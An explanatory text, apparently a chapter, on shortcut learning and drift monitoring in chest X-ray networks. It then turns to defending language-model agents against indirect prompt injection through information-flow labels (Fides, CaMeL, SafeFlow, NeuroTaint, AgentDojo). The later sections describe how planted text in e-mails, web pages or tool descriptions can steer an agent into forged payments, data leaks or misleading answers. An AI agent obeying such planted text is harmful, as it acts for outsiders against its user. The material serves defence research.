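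|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the first two networks' lower scores there could be due to chance, but the third network's drop was too large for that. When the researchers tested the third network on each of its two sources separately, it scored 0.733 at NIH and 0.805 at Mount Sinai, about the same as the networks trained on one source. Pooling the data had barely improved its ability to find pneumonia within either hospital. It scored 0.931 on the mixture because it could also rank one hospital's patients above the other's.

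### How the hospital became evidence of disease

At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. In the pooled data, about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the other images. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, regardless of how the lungs look, has an AUC of about (1 + 0.91 − 0.20)/2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested such a rule and measured an AUC of 0.861.

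A network can use this shortcut only if it can tell the hospitals apart, and one trained to do so correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark left or right, which differs in style between hospitals. Covering the tokens would not have helped, because many other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suspect the cause is subtle differences in how hospitals take, process or compress images.

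The same thing happened within one hospital, Mount Sinai. A network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without an error in 6,254 images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers learned only after looking through the images by hand that the departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that one department's images were stored with black and white inverted.

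To test whether the difference in disease rates caused the problem, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 cases, each with half its cases from each hospital. Every set had 5% pneumonia overall, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
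| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

A developer who tested only on new images from the two training hospitals would have chosen the first network, which was the worst of the five in Indiana.

### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, many research teams trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Several took all their COVID-19 images from one source and all their other images from another, so any difference between the sources separated the two groups perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; journal version 2021) trained a network the same way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They used 408 COVID-19 images that others had collected from publications and websites, and the NIH images as the other group.

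The network lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained a network on the Spanish images, where both groups came from the same region. It also did badly on outside data, and simpler networks did no better.

The networks used some information from the lungs, but they also relied on the left and right markers, arrows drawn on published figures, and the edges of the image. In the COVID-19 images the shoulders tended to reach the upper border, while in the others they were slightly lower. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that signs of disease accounted for less than half of the networks' performance.

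### The conditions behind a single image

The two studies suggest a longer list of conditions than the declared input would. These networks take one image as input, and a designer working from that description might list only "a frontal chest X-ray of an adult."

| Condition | Trace in the image | Possible signal outside the pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital and department | markers, text, compression | names in the image file's header |
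| Scanner | contrast, sharpness, inverted colours | manufacturer and model in the header |
| Patient's position | shoulders, heart outline, image edges | the recorded view and whether the scanner was portable |
| Patient mix | signs of age and sex | patient records |
| Disease rate | none in any single image | share of positive findings over several weeks |

A hospital has an advantage over a car in fog because its records already contain many of these conditions, but the records can be wrong or incomplete. Zech and colleagues found inconsistent labels for frontal and side views in two of their three sources, and about 7% of the Mount Sinai images had no label showing whether the scanner was portable.

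The disease rate affects how many of a network's positive results are correct, even if the network uses no shortcuts. If a network detects 95% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 70% of patients without it, about 62% of its positive results are correct at Mount Sinai's disease rate, but only about 3% at Indiana's.

### Testing at another hospital

Testing a network on images from a hospital that supplied no training data can show that it depends on something specific to its training hospitals, without anyone having to guess what that is beforehand. The test doesn't identify the shortcut, and it misses shortcuts that work at every hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in new hospitals too, so a COVID-19 detector could use either one and still pass the test. Zech and colleagues mention that detectors for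 pneumothorax (air around the lung) may learn to find the chest tube used to treat it. Such a detector could do well on every hospital's archived images but miss the condition in an emergency patient who has not yet received a tube.

### Altering one factor at a time

Researchers can also change one feature of an image and measure how the output changes. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left and right markers between a COVID-19 image and another image and measured the effect in log-odds, which for a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The probabilities in the table are illustrations, calculated by applying the measured changes to a plausible starting probability.

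| Alteration | Measured change in log-odds | Probability of COVID-19 before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 image's marker moved to the other image | +13.85 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Other image's marker moved to the COVID-19 image | −5.63 | 90% | 3% |
| Shoulders moved to the top corners of an image without COVID-19 | +6.57 | 1% | 88% |

Pasting anything into an X-ray might disturb a network, so for each alteration the researchers also moved 1,000 random patches of the same size. By their reported probabilities, none of these patches had a larger effect than the marker in the COVID-19 image, and only four did in each of the other two cases. Altering the images follows the same reasoning as rerunning TaxiNet with shadows switched off. It gives the strongest evidence of the three methods, but someone must first suspect the marker.

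### Attribution maps

Attribution maps can supply the suspicion. They give each pixel a score for its contribution to the output and display the scores as a heat map over the image. DeGrave and colleagues used a method called expected gradients:

*score of pixel i = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ*.

Here *x* is the image, *x′* is a reference image, and *f* is the network's output. The program gradually blends the reference into the image, measures at each stage how sensitive the output is to the pixel, and averages over many stages and references.

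The maps pointed to the markers, the image edges and the shoulders, but they have several weaknesses:

- The scores depend on the reference. A pixel with the same value in both images scores zero, however much the network uses it. DeGrave and colleagues compared two sets of references and got similar maps, which is a sensible check.
- A map shows where the network is sensitive but not why. A bright patch over the lung could reflect pneumonia or the contrast of one manufacturer's scanner.
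- Missing features are easy to overlook. The map highlighted the shoulders only after the researchers had moved them to the top of the image, although their absence from that spot had also affected the result.
- Some cues are spread over the whole picture, as the hospital's signature was in the NIH images, and a map cannot mark them as a distinct spot.

Zech and colleagues call such heat maps inexact. A designer should use them to choose which factors to alter, but should not treat a map centred on the lungs as evidence that the network is sound.

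DeGrave and colleagues also trained a second type of network to make images without COVID-19 resemble the COVID-19 set, and the reverse. The converted images differed from the originals in the lungs, but also in the markers and borders. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes a test for specific shortcuts that uses networks built to detect a single property, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these networks can separate the COVID-19 images from the rest, the property is a possible shortcut. The test found both the sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public data set assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three sets that medical professionals had curated. It can only find shortcuts that someone has built a network to detect.

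### What has changed since

Current commercial products may not share the shortcuts of the 2018 and 2020 networks. Research networks, however, have continued to lose accuracy when the source of the images changes. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* (2023) reports lower AUCs after sudden changes in the X-ray manufacturer, the patients' ages or the department. The paper's drift monitor, which looks for systematic changes in the data over time, reacted most strongly to changes in manufacturer.

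In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested two public networks on 22,433 NIH images. Both networks had been trained on other collections, and neither reached the minimum average AUC of 0.75 that the researchers had set. They have the same design as the network in the 2018 study, so this result is weak evidence about the newest products.

### When the input changes but accuracy does not

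A hospital's images change constantly, so an alarm for every change would be useless. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, examined 239,235 chest X-rays that a Canadian hospital group took between 2016 and 2020. Their network checked for 14 findings, and their monitors compared recent images with earlier ones. One monitor used a summary of each image, another used the network's outputs, and a third used both.

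The combined monitor detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, both with a delay. The network's average AUC hardly changed, which shows that inputs can drift without a loss of accuracy. But the network had no category for COVID-19, so its AUC covers only the 14 older findings and doesn't show that the network was safe during the pandemic. The researchers also excluded images from rarely used scanners, so the study doesn't show how the monitors would react to a new scanner.

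In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) found shifts that did reduce accuracy among 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. Their model used health records, not X-rays, to predict death within two weeks. Their monitor detected a drop in the number of BNP tests (a blood test for heart failure) at one hospital, and the model's AUC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. A list that covers only instruments and patients would probably omit a change in how often doctors order a test. The monitor found no shift when two hospitals replaced their troponin test with a more sensitive version, a change that a designer would probably have listed.

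Badea and colleagues explain why a monitor can react to a harmless change. Suppose a network's output is the sum of two internal signals. If a new scanner raises the first by 3 and lowers the second by 3, a monitor of the internal signals detects a large shift, but the output stays the same. The networks they tested have 1,024 internal signals at the last stage, and they studied five outputs, so the signals can move in 1,019 independent directions without affecting those outputs.

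They created changes of this kind on purpose. The monitor of internal signals raised an alarm in all six tests, and the output monitor raised none. They then altered the images in 30 ways, such as adding blur, noise or rotation. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%.

| Change | Study | Did a monitor react? | Did accuracy fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First COVID-19 wave | Kore and colleagues | yes, after a delay | no, for 14 older findings |
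| Fewer BNP tests | Subasri and colleagues | yes | yes, in some patient groups |
| Model moved from community to academic hospitals | Subasri and colleagues | yes | yes, by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over |
| New X-ray manufacturer | *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* | yes | yes |
| Internal change that leaves the outputs alone | Badea and colleagues | internal monitor only | negligibly |

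Monitoring the outputs is not always enough. In Badea and colleagues' tests, the average shift in the output probabilities best predicted how much the errors in those probabilities would grow, and the internal signals did no better than assuming the average loss every time. But an internal signal best predicted a fall in AUC. A designer therefore has to decide which kind of error matters before choosing a signal. The tests also used only artificial changes, and nobody has shown that these resemble what happens when a hospital replaces a scanner.

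### How many images a monitor needs

Kore and colleagues also tested how many extra patients of one type it took for the monitor to detect the change. It detected a 5% addition of patients aged 18 to 35, but needed about 30% for patients over 65. It detected a 40% addition of men with 4,000 images, but never detected the extra men with 500. A hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would need 40 days to collect 4,000, and one that takes 20 a day would need more than six months.

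When the hospital already records a condition, checking the records is faster than analysing the pixels. If half of the usual patients are men, and additional men come to make up 40% of all patients, the share of men rises to 70%. Comparing the recorded sex of 100 earlier and 100 recent patients would usually reveal a change that large. A single new name in the image header is enough to reveal a new scanner model or department. Monitors that analyse the pixels are more useful for conditions that nobody records, such as a change in image processing.

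Other studies used smaller samples. Subasri and colleagues got their best results with 1,000 hospital stays and a strict threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024) describes a simulation in which monitoring 100 images a day distinguished adult from child X-rays and one hospital's images from another's. These abrupt changes are easier to detect than a gradual rise in the patients' average age.

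### What to do after an alarm

An alarm in a car has to trigger a fallback within seconds. In most hospitals a radiologist still reads the image, so a drift alarm can prompt a check of the network rather than switch it off. Kore and colleagues suggest using drift alarms to decide when to pay experts to label new images. They also note that a sample can hide a loss of accuracy if it no longer matches the patients. If a network errs on 10% of men and 20% of women, a monthly sample of 90 men and 10 women gives an error rate of 11%. If women later make up 90% of patients, the true rate rises to 19%, but a sample that still has 90 men and 10 women gives 11%.

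Subasri and colleagues also retrained their model whenever the monitor detected a shift. They report that during the pandemic this raised the AUC by 0.44 compared with leaving the model unchanged. That would put the unchanged model's AUC at 0.56 or lower, barely better than guessing, so the result needs confirmation elsewhere. Retraining also has risks, such as losing what the model had learned before.

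Switching a network off also has a disadvantage. At the Mayo Clinic in the United States, specialists took a median of 19 minutes to prepare images of the brain's arteries when a network had outlined the arteries first, and 44 minutes when it had failed. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the clinic monitors this and 16 other algorithms, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. The monitoring system raises an alert when an unfamiliar scanner model appears or a setting falls outside the range seen before. Staff can widen the range once the algorithm has proved adequate with the new values.

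Most of the problems that Cook and colleagues describe were simpler than drift. Two algorithms stopped receiving images, one because someone had changed the description attached to a type of scan. A count of weekly runs revealed both failures. Monitoring image content could not have detected them, because there were no images to check.

### What regulators expect

Monitoring of this quality seems uncommon. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) describes current practice as often manual and reactive, relying on users' comments, audits and reports of harm.

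In 2021, regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain published joint principles for machine learning in medical devices, which include monitoring deployed models. The principles focus on safety and performance and don't specify which inputs to monitor. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025) mentions a precedent for more specific rules, the US quality programme for mammography, which regularly reviews a provider's equipment, staff and image quality. Subasri and colleagues say that the rules on retraining don't clearly define which parts of a system may change after authorisation.

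The question is more urgent if no radiologist reads the image. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026), which considers this possibility for the United Kingdom, warns that hospitals would lose their usual way of finding discrepancies and that reports of harm would probably be too rare to replace it. It suggests that radiologists could read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI called normal.

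Such a sample is slow to reveal a rise in errors. Suppose an AI component clears 2,000 X-rays a month, radiologists reread 100 of them, and 1% of the cleared images show disease. The radiologists would find about one missed case a month. If a new scanner doubled the error rate, they would find about two, and that difference could easily be chance in a single month. An alert for new scanner names would be triggered by the scanner's first image.

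## Language-model agents: tracking which text may influence an action

The chest X-ray networks depended on which hospital had supplied the image, a condition nobody had listed. An assistant built on a language model similarly depends on who wrote the text it reads. Such an assistant, usually called an agent, works in a loop. The model reads the conversation so far and requests a tool, and the surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation for the next round. The tools may open e-mail, web pages and files, and may also send messages or transfer money.

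The model receives the user's request and a stranger's e-mail as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell instructions from other material. An outsider can therefore write text that steers the agent's next action, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe three kinds of attacker. The one with the least access has no direct access to the agent and can only change something it may later retrieve, such as a web page, but they consider this scenario highly realistic. An outsider can also do harm by planting false data instead of instructions, such as a wrong value for a payment.

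Developers add filters to catch planted instructions and train models to ignore them. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that these defences make an attack less likely but give no strong assurance. These researchers and others have therefore built agents that limit what a misled model can do.

### Which text can reach which action

To decide what to monitor in such an agent, the designer must work out which inputs can influence which actions. They start by listing everything that can enter the conversation and who could have written it. For an assistant that pays a company's bills, the list might look like this.

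| Input | Who can write it | May it steer a payment? |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | the user | yes |
| Supplier register | the company's finance staff | yes |
| Body of an e-mail | anyone who knows the address | no |
| Sender's address | the sender, but mail servers can authenticate it | only if authenticated |
| Web page | its owner and anyone who can comment on it | no |
| Tool descriptions | the tool's developer | only if the company trusts the developer |
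| Agent's memory | whoever wrote the text it stored earlier | depends on the stored text |

Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, but Kim and colleagues list tool descriptions among the places where attackers plant instructions. A designer who installs third-party tools therefore has to check their descriptions separately.

The list of actions, or sinks, needs the same care. Payments and password changes are obvious entries, but a tool that only reads can also be a sink, because fetching a web page shows the page's owner what the agent asked for. Costa and colleagues restricted 27 tools in their tests.

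### Labels and how they combine

Information-flow control records these origins in labels. An integrity label shows whether an outsider could have written a piece of data, and a confidentiality label shows who may read it. When a program combines data, the result's label is at least as restrictive as each input's. Combining trusted and untrusted data gives an untrusted result, and only people who may read every input may read the result. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

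A policy defines which labels may reach a sink. Costa and colleagues use two basic rules:

1. The agent may take a consequential action only if the decision to act and all the details of the action come from trusted data.
2. The agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

The first rule alone lets the agent send a confidential file to anyone the user names, on the assumption that the user meant it. The second rule alone stops the agent from sending confidential data to an outsider, but does not stop the outsider from steering the agent. Ordinary code checks both rules just before a tool runs, so the result does not depend on how persuasive the planted text was.

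### Paying an invoice

Suppose a user asks the assistant to pay the invoice that Northfield Printing, a supplier, sent this week. The first rule applies to payments.

| Step | New text in the conversation | Label of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the user's request | trusted |
| 2 | Northfield's account number from the supplier register | trusted |
| 3 | Northfield's e-mail asking for €480 | untrusted |
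| 4 | the model's request to pay €480 into the registered account | untrusted |

The payment request in step 4 is correct, but the policy blocks it because the model wrote it after reading the e-mail, and nobody can show which parts of the e-mail influenced it. If the user then asks the assistant to move a meeting, the policy blocks that too, because the e-mail is still in the conversation. This is a simple case of over-tainting, where a single untrusted document marks everything the model writes afterwards as untrusted.

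The problem grows with the length of the conversation. If one document in twenty comes from an outsider, a conversation has about a 36% chance of still being trusted after 20 documents and about an 8% chance after 50.

### Planning before reading

In April 2023, the software developer Simon Willison proposed a way around this on his weblog. One model takes the user's request and can use tools. A second model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The first model receives only a name for the second one's output, such as "summary 1", and can pass that name to the user or to a tool.

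Willison's pattern protects the choice of steps, but the content behind a name can still be false. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed this gap in 2025 with CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on a later extension, explains how it works. The planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the invoice, the program could be:

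```
1  mail    = latest_email(sender="Northfield Printing")
2  amount  = ask_reader("What is the total due?", mail)
3  account = supplier_register("Northfield Printing")
4  send_money(account, amount)
```

The planning model writes all four lines before any model reads the e-mail. An interpreter, an ordinary program, then runs them and calls the tools. In line 2 it gives the e-mail to the reading model, which has no tools. The interpreter stores each value with a record of its sources and who may read it. Here `account` comes from the register and `amount` comes from the e-mail. Planted instructions in the e-mail can change `amount`, but they cannot add a fifth line or replace `account`.

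Before line 4 runs, the interpreter calls a policy, a Python function that takes the requested tool, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". A designer might require a trusted source for the account number and allow an untrusted amount up to €500. This policy would allow the €480 payment and deny payment of a false invoice for €4,800. It would also allow payment of a false invoice for €499, but the money would go to Northfield's registered account, so an outsider would gain nothing. If Northfield is a new supplier, its account number appears only on the invoice, so the policy denies the payment until someone confirms the number another way.

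*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) estimates that the two-model design roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that the delay can exceed ten seconds when the second model has to read ten e-mails. In the paper's internal tests, reusing earlier plans and replacing some model calls with fixed parsing code cut the delay by up to half.

### Hiding only the untrusted parts

Fides, the agent that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, chooses its steps one at a time instead of planning them all first. When a tool returns a result, the program compares the label of each field with the label of the conversation. If adding a field would make the conversation's label stricter, the program stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Otherwise the model reads the field directly. The model can therefore read an authenticated sender and a date while the body of the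 same e-mail stays hidden.

When the model uses a variable in a tool request, the program fills in the content together with its label. The decision to call the tool can then be trusted even when one of its arguments is not. For example, the policy can require a trusted recipient for a message but allow untrusted text.

Sometimes the agent needs information from the hidden text before it can choose the next step. Fides can pass the text to an isolated model and limit the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. In one test task, the user wants to reserve a hotel room if the hotel's rating is above 4. The isolated model reads the reviews, and the planning model learns only that the answer is "true". A policy can accept such an answer because a single yes or no cannot contain instructions.

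That reasoning has limits, because a single wrong yes-or-no answer can do harm when it decides whether to pay, and twenty such answers together can distinguish more than a million cases. Costa and colleagues also tested their agent without the strict limits on answers, because most of the test tasks did not need them, so their figures do not measure how well those limits work.

### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

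Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. They paired each task with every attack goal from the same setting and ran everything five times. The table gives the number of successful attacks after the researchers checked them by hand, and the share of tasks completed without an attack.

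| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary, with policies | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| Hidden variables only, with policies | 0 | 48% | 44% | 56% | 35% |
| Fides, no policies | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| Fides, with policies | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

These agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The second row shows that over-tainting halved the ordinary agent's completion rate on workspace tasks and cut it even more on banking and Slack tasks. It hardly affected travel tasks, because many of them need only tools that the policies allow in an untrusted conversation as long as no confidential data leaks.

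Averaged over the four settings, Fides with policies completed 50% of tasks and the ordinary agent with policies completed 42%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the figures were 61% and 44%. Some of Fides's failures with GPT-4o came from the model confusing variable names or requesting data it did not need, so newer models would probably do better still.

The agent with hidden variables and no isolated model cannot read untrusted text. With o1, it completed only about 20% of tasks. Some of its successes were guesses; for example, it named the right hotel without reading a review.

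A simpler defence, which lets the model remove unneeded tools at the start of each task, allowed 20 successful attacks. It cannot stop an attack that uses a tool the task needs.

The zeros are good evidence that the policy checks work as designed, but three choices in the tests make them look more general than they are. First, Costa and colleagues did not count an attack as successful if the policy had allowed the action. In one such case, planted text made the agent add a calendar entry with no participants, which leaked nothing but was still an action caused by an outsider.

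The second is that the researchers labeled a field untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, and outside a benchmark nobody has a list of the fields attackers will use. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. Amounts and dates counted as trusted, so the agent could read them. It judged a large transaction suspicious and changed the password without reading the hidden description. In a real bank, the sender of a payment chooses its amount, so an outsider could have triggered the change by sending a large one.

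The third choice matters most for the invoice. For payments, the tested policy checked only whether the decision to pay was trusted, not the labels of the arguments. It would therefore allow a payment to an account number that the model passed on from the e-mail as a hidden variable. Stopping forged account numbers requires the stricter rule, under which the account number must also be trusted. The completion rates in the table do not reflect that rule's effect.

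Fides controls where confidential data goes, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of tools. If the agent reads a medical file and then books an appointment at a cancer clinic, the booking reveals something about the file even if it contains no text from it. This resembles the missed branch in the braking program, where marked data decided whether to assign a constant but the constant carried no mark. Costa and colleagues accept this gap deliberately, because closing it would essentially mean forbidding any publicly visible action after the agent had read something confidential.

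### Keeping labels when agents pass on work

Several designs from 2026 deal with agents that hand tasks to other agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a gap that appears when each agent runs its own copy of CaMeL. The first agent can put a value from an untrusted document into the instructions it writes for the second. The second agent treats those instructions as its user's request, so the untrusted text influences the second agent's plan.

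The proposed interpreter keeps instructions and data in separate channels. Values pass to the second agent as variables and keep their labels, so each agent can enforce the same policy on them. However, the evaluation used a trivial security policy, so it tested whether instructions were protected but not whether rules about payments or recipients were enforced.

*SafeFlow* (2026) labels protected data, irreversible actions and attempts to override the agents' control settings, and copies the labels along every message between agents. It blocks an action when protected data would leave the system, or when untrusted text reaches the part that plans or selects tools. It allows other labelled actions only if the task needs them and the user has authorised the target. A model may supply evidence for such a decision, but its explanation cannot remove a label. This is sensible because the model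 may have read planted text.

Another way to reduce over-tainting is to work out which messages influenced an answer. Costa and colleagues describe earlier work by Siddiqui and others that identifies the influential messages, then has the model write the answer again from those messages alone. The new answer takes only their labels. The model did not read the other messages when writing it, so their text cannot have directly shaped the wording.

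### Estimating influence through the model

Labels cannot show whether an untrusted document changed a particular action. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, try to estimate this with NeuroTaint, a program that examines an agent's log after the run. They look for three kinds of influence that ordinary taint analysis misses:

- The agent rewrites the text. A passage from a web page turns up in a report in different words.
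- The text changes a choice. A search result leads the agent to a different tool, although nothing from the result appears in the request to that tool.
- The influence returns later. The agent stores a document in its memory on Monday and uses it for a report on Thursday, when the labels from Monday's session no longer exist.

For the third kind, NeuroTaint saves the labels with the stored text and restores them when the agent retrieves it. It also keeps a graph of the tool calls to trace later actions back to earlier sources. At each sensitive action, it compares the action with every source that could have reached it, starting with the check that takes the least computation.

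The researchers tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios they built on 20 existing agent frameworks. In 200 scenarios, the outside text should influence the action, and in the other 200 it should not. They ran each scenario five times and counted a detection if NeuroTaint raised an alarm in at least three runs. The table groups the 200 positive scenarios by the check they mainly required.

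| Check | How it works | Influences found |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | adds a unique code to the source text and looks for the code in the action | 15 of 15 |
| Shared wording | measures how much of the text appears in both places in the same order | 45 of 45 |
| Similar meaning | compares numerical summaries of the two texts | 75 of 85 |
| Similar passage | compares the action with one piece of the source at a time | 15 of 15 |
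| Replacement | replaces the source with neutral text and asks whether the action would still happen | 37 of 40 |

NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 influences (93.5%) and raised 16 false alarms, so 92% of its alarms were correct. Most of the influences it missed involved text that the agent had reworded several times. The audit added a quarter of a second per run on average.

NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where the action only shared a topic with the outside text, and these accounted for 14 of its 16 false alarms. An office assistant writes most of its messages about topics that also appear in its incoming mail. If half of the 200 harmless scenarios had involved only a shared topic, the share of alarms that were correct would have fallen from 92% to about 65%.

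The settings may also have made the result look better than it should. Cai and colleagues normally treated two texts as related when their similarity score reached 0.60, but they raised the threshold to 0.95 for what they call "safe-control policies". If those policies applied to the harmless scenarios, the test was easier than real use, where nobody knows beforehand which runs are harmless.

### Comparing an estimate with a label

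Cai and colleagues ran an implementation of Fides on the same scenarios, and it missed 92 influences and raised 106 false alarms. The comparison is not quite fair to Fides, which is designed to block risky actions, not to judge whether an influence took place. If an agent reads an untrusted page and then sends a report, Fides is supposed to flag the action even when the page had no effect. The implementation raised no alarms on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its misses and may have more to do with how the researchers connected it than with labels.

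The two programs scored almost the same on two existing benchmarks where the question was whether the agent had done something unsafe, so NeuroTaint's advantage appears only on the test set its own developers built. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, note that neither the NeuroTaint paper nor the Fides paper had been peer reviewed when they compiled their survey, and advise more caution about results in this area than about better-established ones.

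Cai and colleagues also replaced the small model that ran the agents with stronger ones. With Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint detected influence in only 55% of the positive scenarios. Part of the drop comes from safer behavior, because a stronger model more often refuses before it reaches the sensitive action, which leaves nothing to detect. These refusals are not reported separately from real misses.

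Costa and colleagues' rule covers any text an outsider might write, because it does not depend on what the text says. Even a perfect score on TaintBench would not give NeuroTaint the same guarantee, because the result covers 400 scenarios and an attacker can write something unlike any of them. If an attacker made ten independent attempts and each had a 6.5% chance of escaping notice, the chance that at least one would escape is about 49%. Real attackers could do better, since they can learn from each attempt.

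The replacement check has its own weaknesses. NeuroTaint has a language model read both versions of the conversation and judge whether the agent would still have acted, without rerunning the agent on the neutral text. Nobody has calibrated the model's stated confidence against actual outcomes. Because the model also reads the outsider's text, planted instructions might mislead it too. NeuroTaint replaces only one source at a time, so it could miss the influence of two e-mails that contain the same false claim. When either is replaced, the other remains and the agent acts as before, so neither appears to have mattered.

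These problems make NeuroTaint a poor basis for approving a payment, but it could help improve the list of what to monitor. A designer could run it over a month of logs and look for sources that influenced actions although nobody had marked them as untrusted. In the ten TaintBench scenarios with sources that the designer had trusted or left unlabeled, NeuroTaint found all ten influences, while the Fides implementation found one.

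A strong model can also filter out false alarms. When Cai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 which of the 203 flagged actions a security filter should block, it rejected all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 correct ones.

### Who writes the rules

Every design that blocks actions needs someone to decide which sources to trust and which actions to restrict. This may take less work than it seems, since Costa and colleagues covered their 27 tools with three general rules, but those rules were for a benchmark. A company would need to know, for example, whether a supplier may change its own entry in the register. If so, an outsider can write the account number, and the label "trusted" is wrong in a way that no check at the point of payment would reveal.

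Labeling existing data is also difficult. Costa and colleagues use an e-mail's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, although one of those people may have shared it more widely. *SafeFlow* requires a designer to add the labels, the evidence for each, and an explicit rule for blocking or releasing actions before the system goes into service in a new field. *Operationalizing CaMeL* lists the complexity of managing policies among CaMeL's main limitations.

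The simplest fallback is to ask the user. Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of such requests and that attackers can exploit the habit of approving them. Better planning reduces the number of requests. With GPT-4o, the policies reduced the share of tasks completed by about 42 percentage points for the ordinary agent and about 11 for Fides. If each lost task became one request for approval, a user who gave the agent 20 tasks a day would see eight or nine requests with the ordinary agent and about two with Fides. The request also has to show what the user needs to check. For example, if somebody forged the account number, a request to approve a €480 payment to Northfield has to include that number.

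### When outside text has to decide

Some tasks require the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted document, such as a shared to-do list or a file with payment instructions. Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks as ones where the right steps depend on data the agent has yet to read. These make up 5% of workspace tasks but more than 40% of banking and Slack tasks, and many of the banking tasks that Fides failed were of this type. The policy was right to block these tasks, because an attacker who could write such a file could use it to order a payment.

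Costa and colleagues offer several ways to recover some of these tasks. The isolated model can choose from a short list of permitted actions, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding an e-mail, so an outsider can influence the choice but not add a new one. The planning model can take the policy into account and look for trusted data first. If the user wants a password reset link, for example, the agent could search only mail from authenticated addresses. A third option is to run a document through a filter for planted instructions and then treat it as trusted, but the researchers caution that this can weaken the guarantee because the filter makes mistakes.

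Wang and colleagues distinguish between influencing a decision and justifying it. A false entry in the agent's memory, for example, can cause an action without giving a good reason for it. Labels record possible influence, so even if a policy correctly allows a trusted document to determine an action, someone still has to check whether the document's content is true.

### False content that changes no action

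Labels help least when the outsider wants to change only what the user reads. One AgentDojo attack makes the assistant's answer recommend a particular place to visit. The agent calls the same tools it would have called without the attack and leaks nothing, so Fides allows the attack. Similarly, an e-mail could cause the isolated model to return an empty summary, which the agent would deliver to the right person through a permitted tool.

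Costa and colleagues reply that the false text still carries its untrusted label, so a program can display the label next to the text or withhold the text. A stricter policy would accept text only from trusted sources, but they expect this to make the agent much less useful, since summarising other people's messages is one of the main things users want from it. With a label on the invoice amount, the user would at least know that the figure came from the supplier's e-mail and could compare it with the original order before paying.
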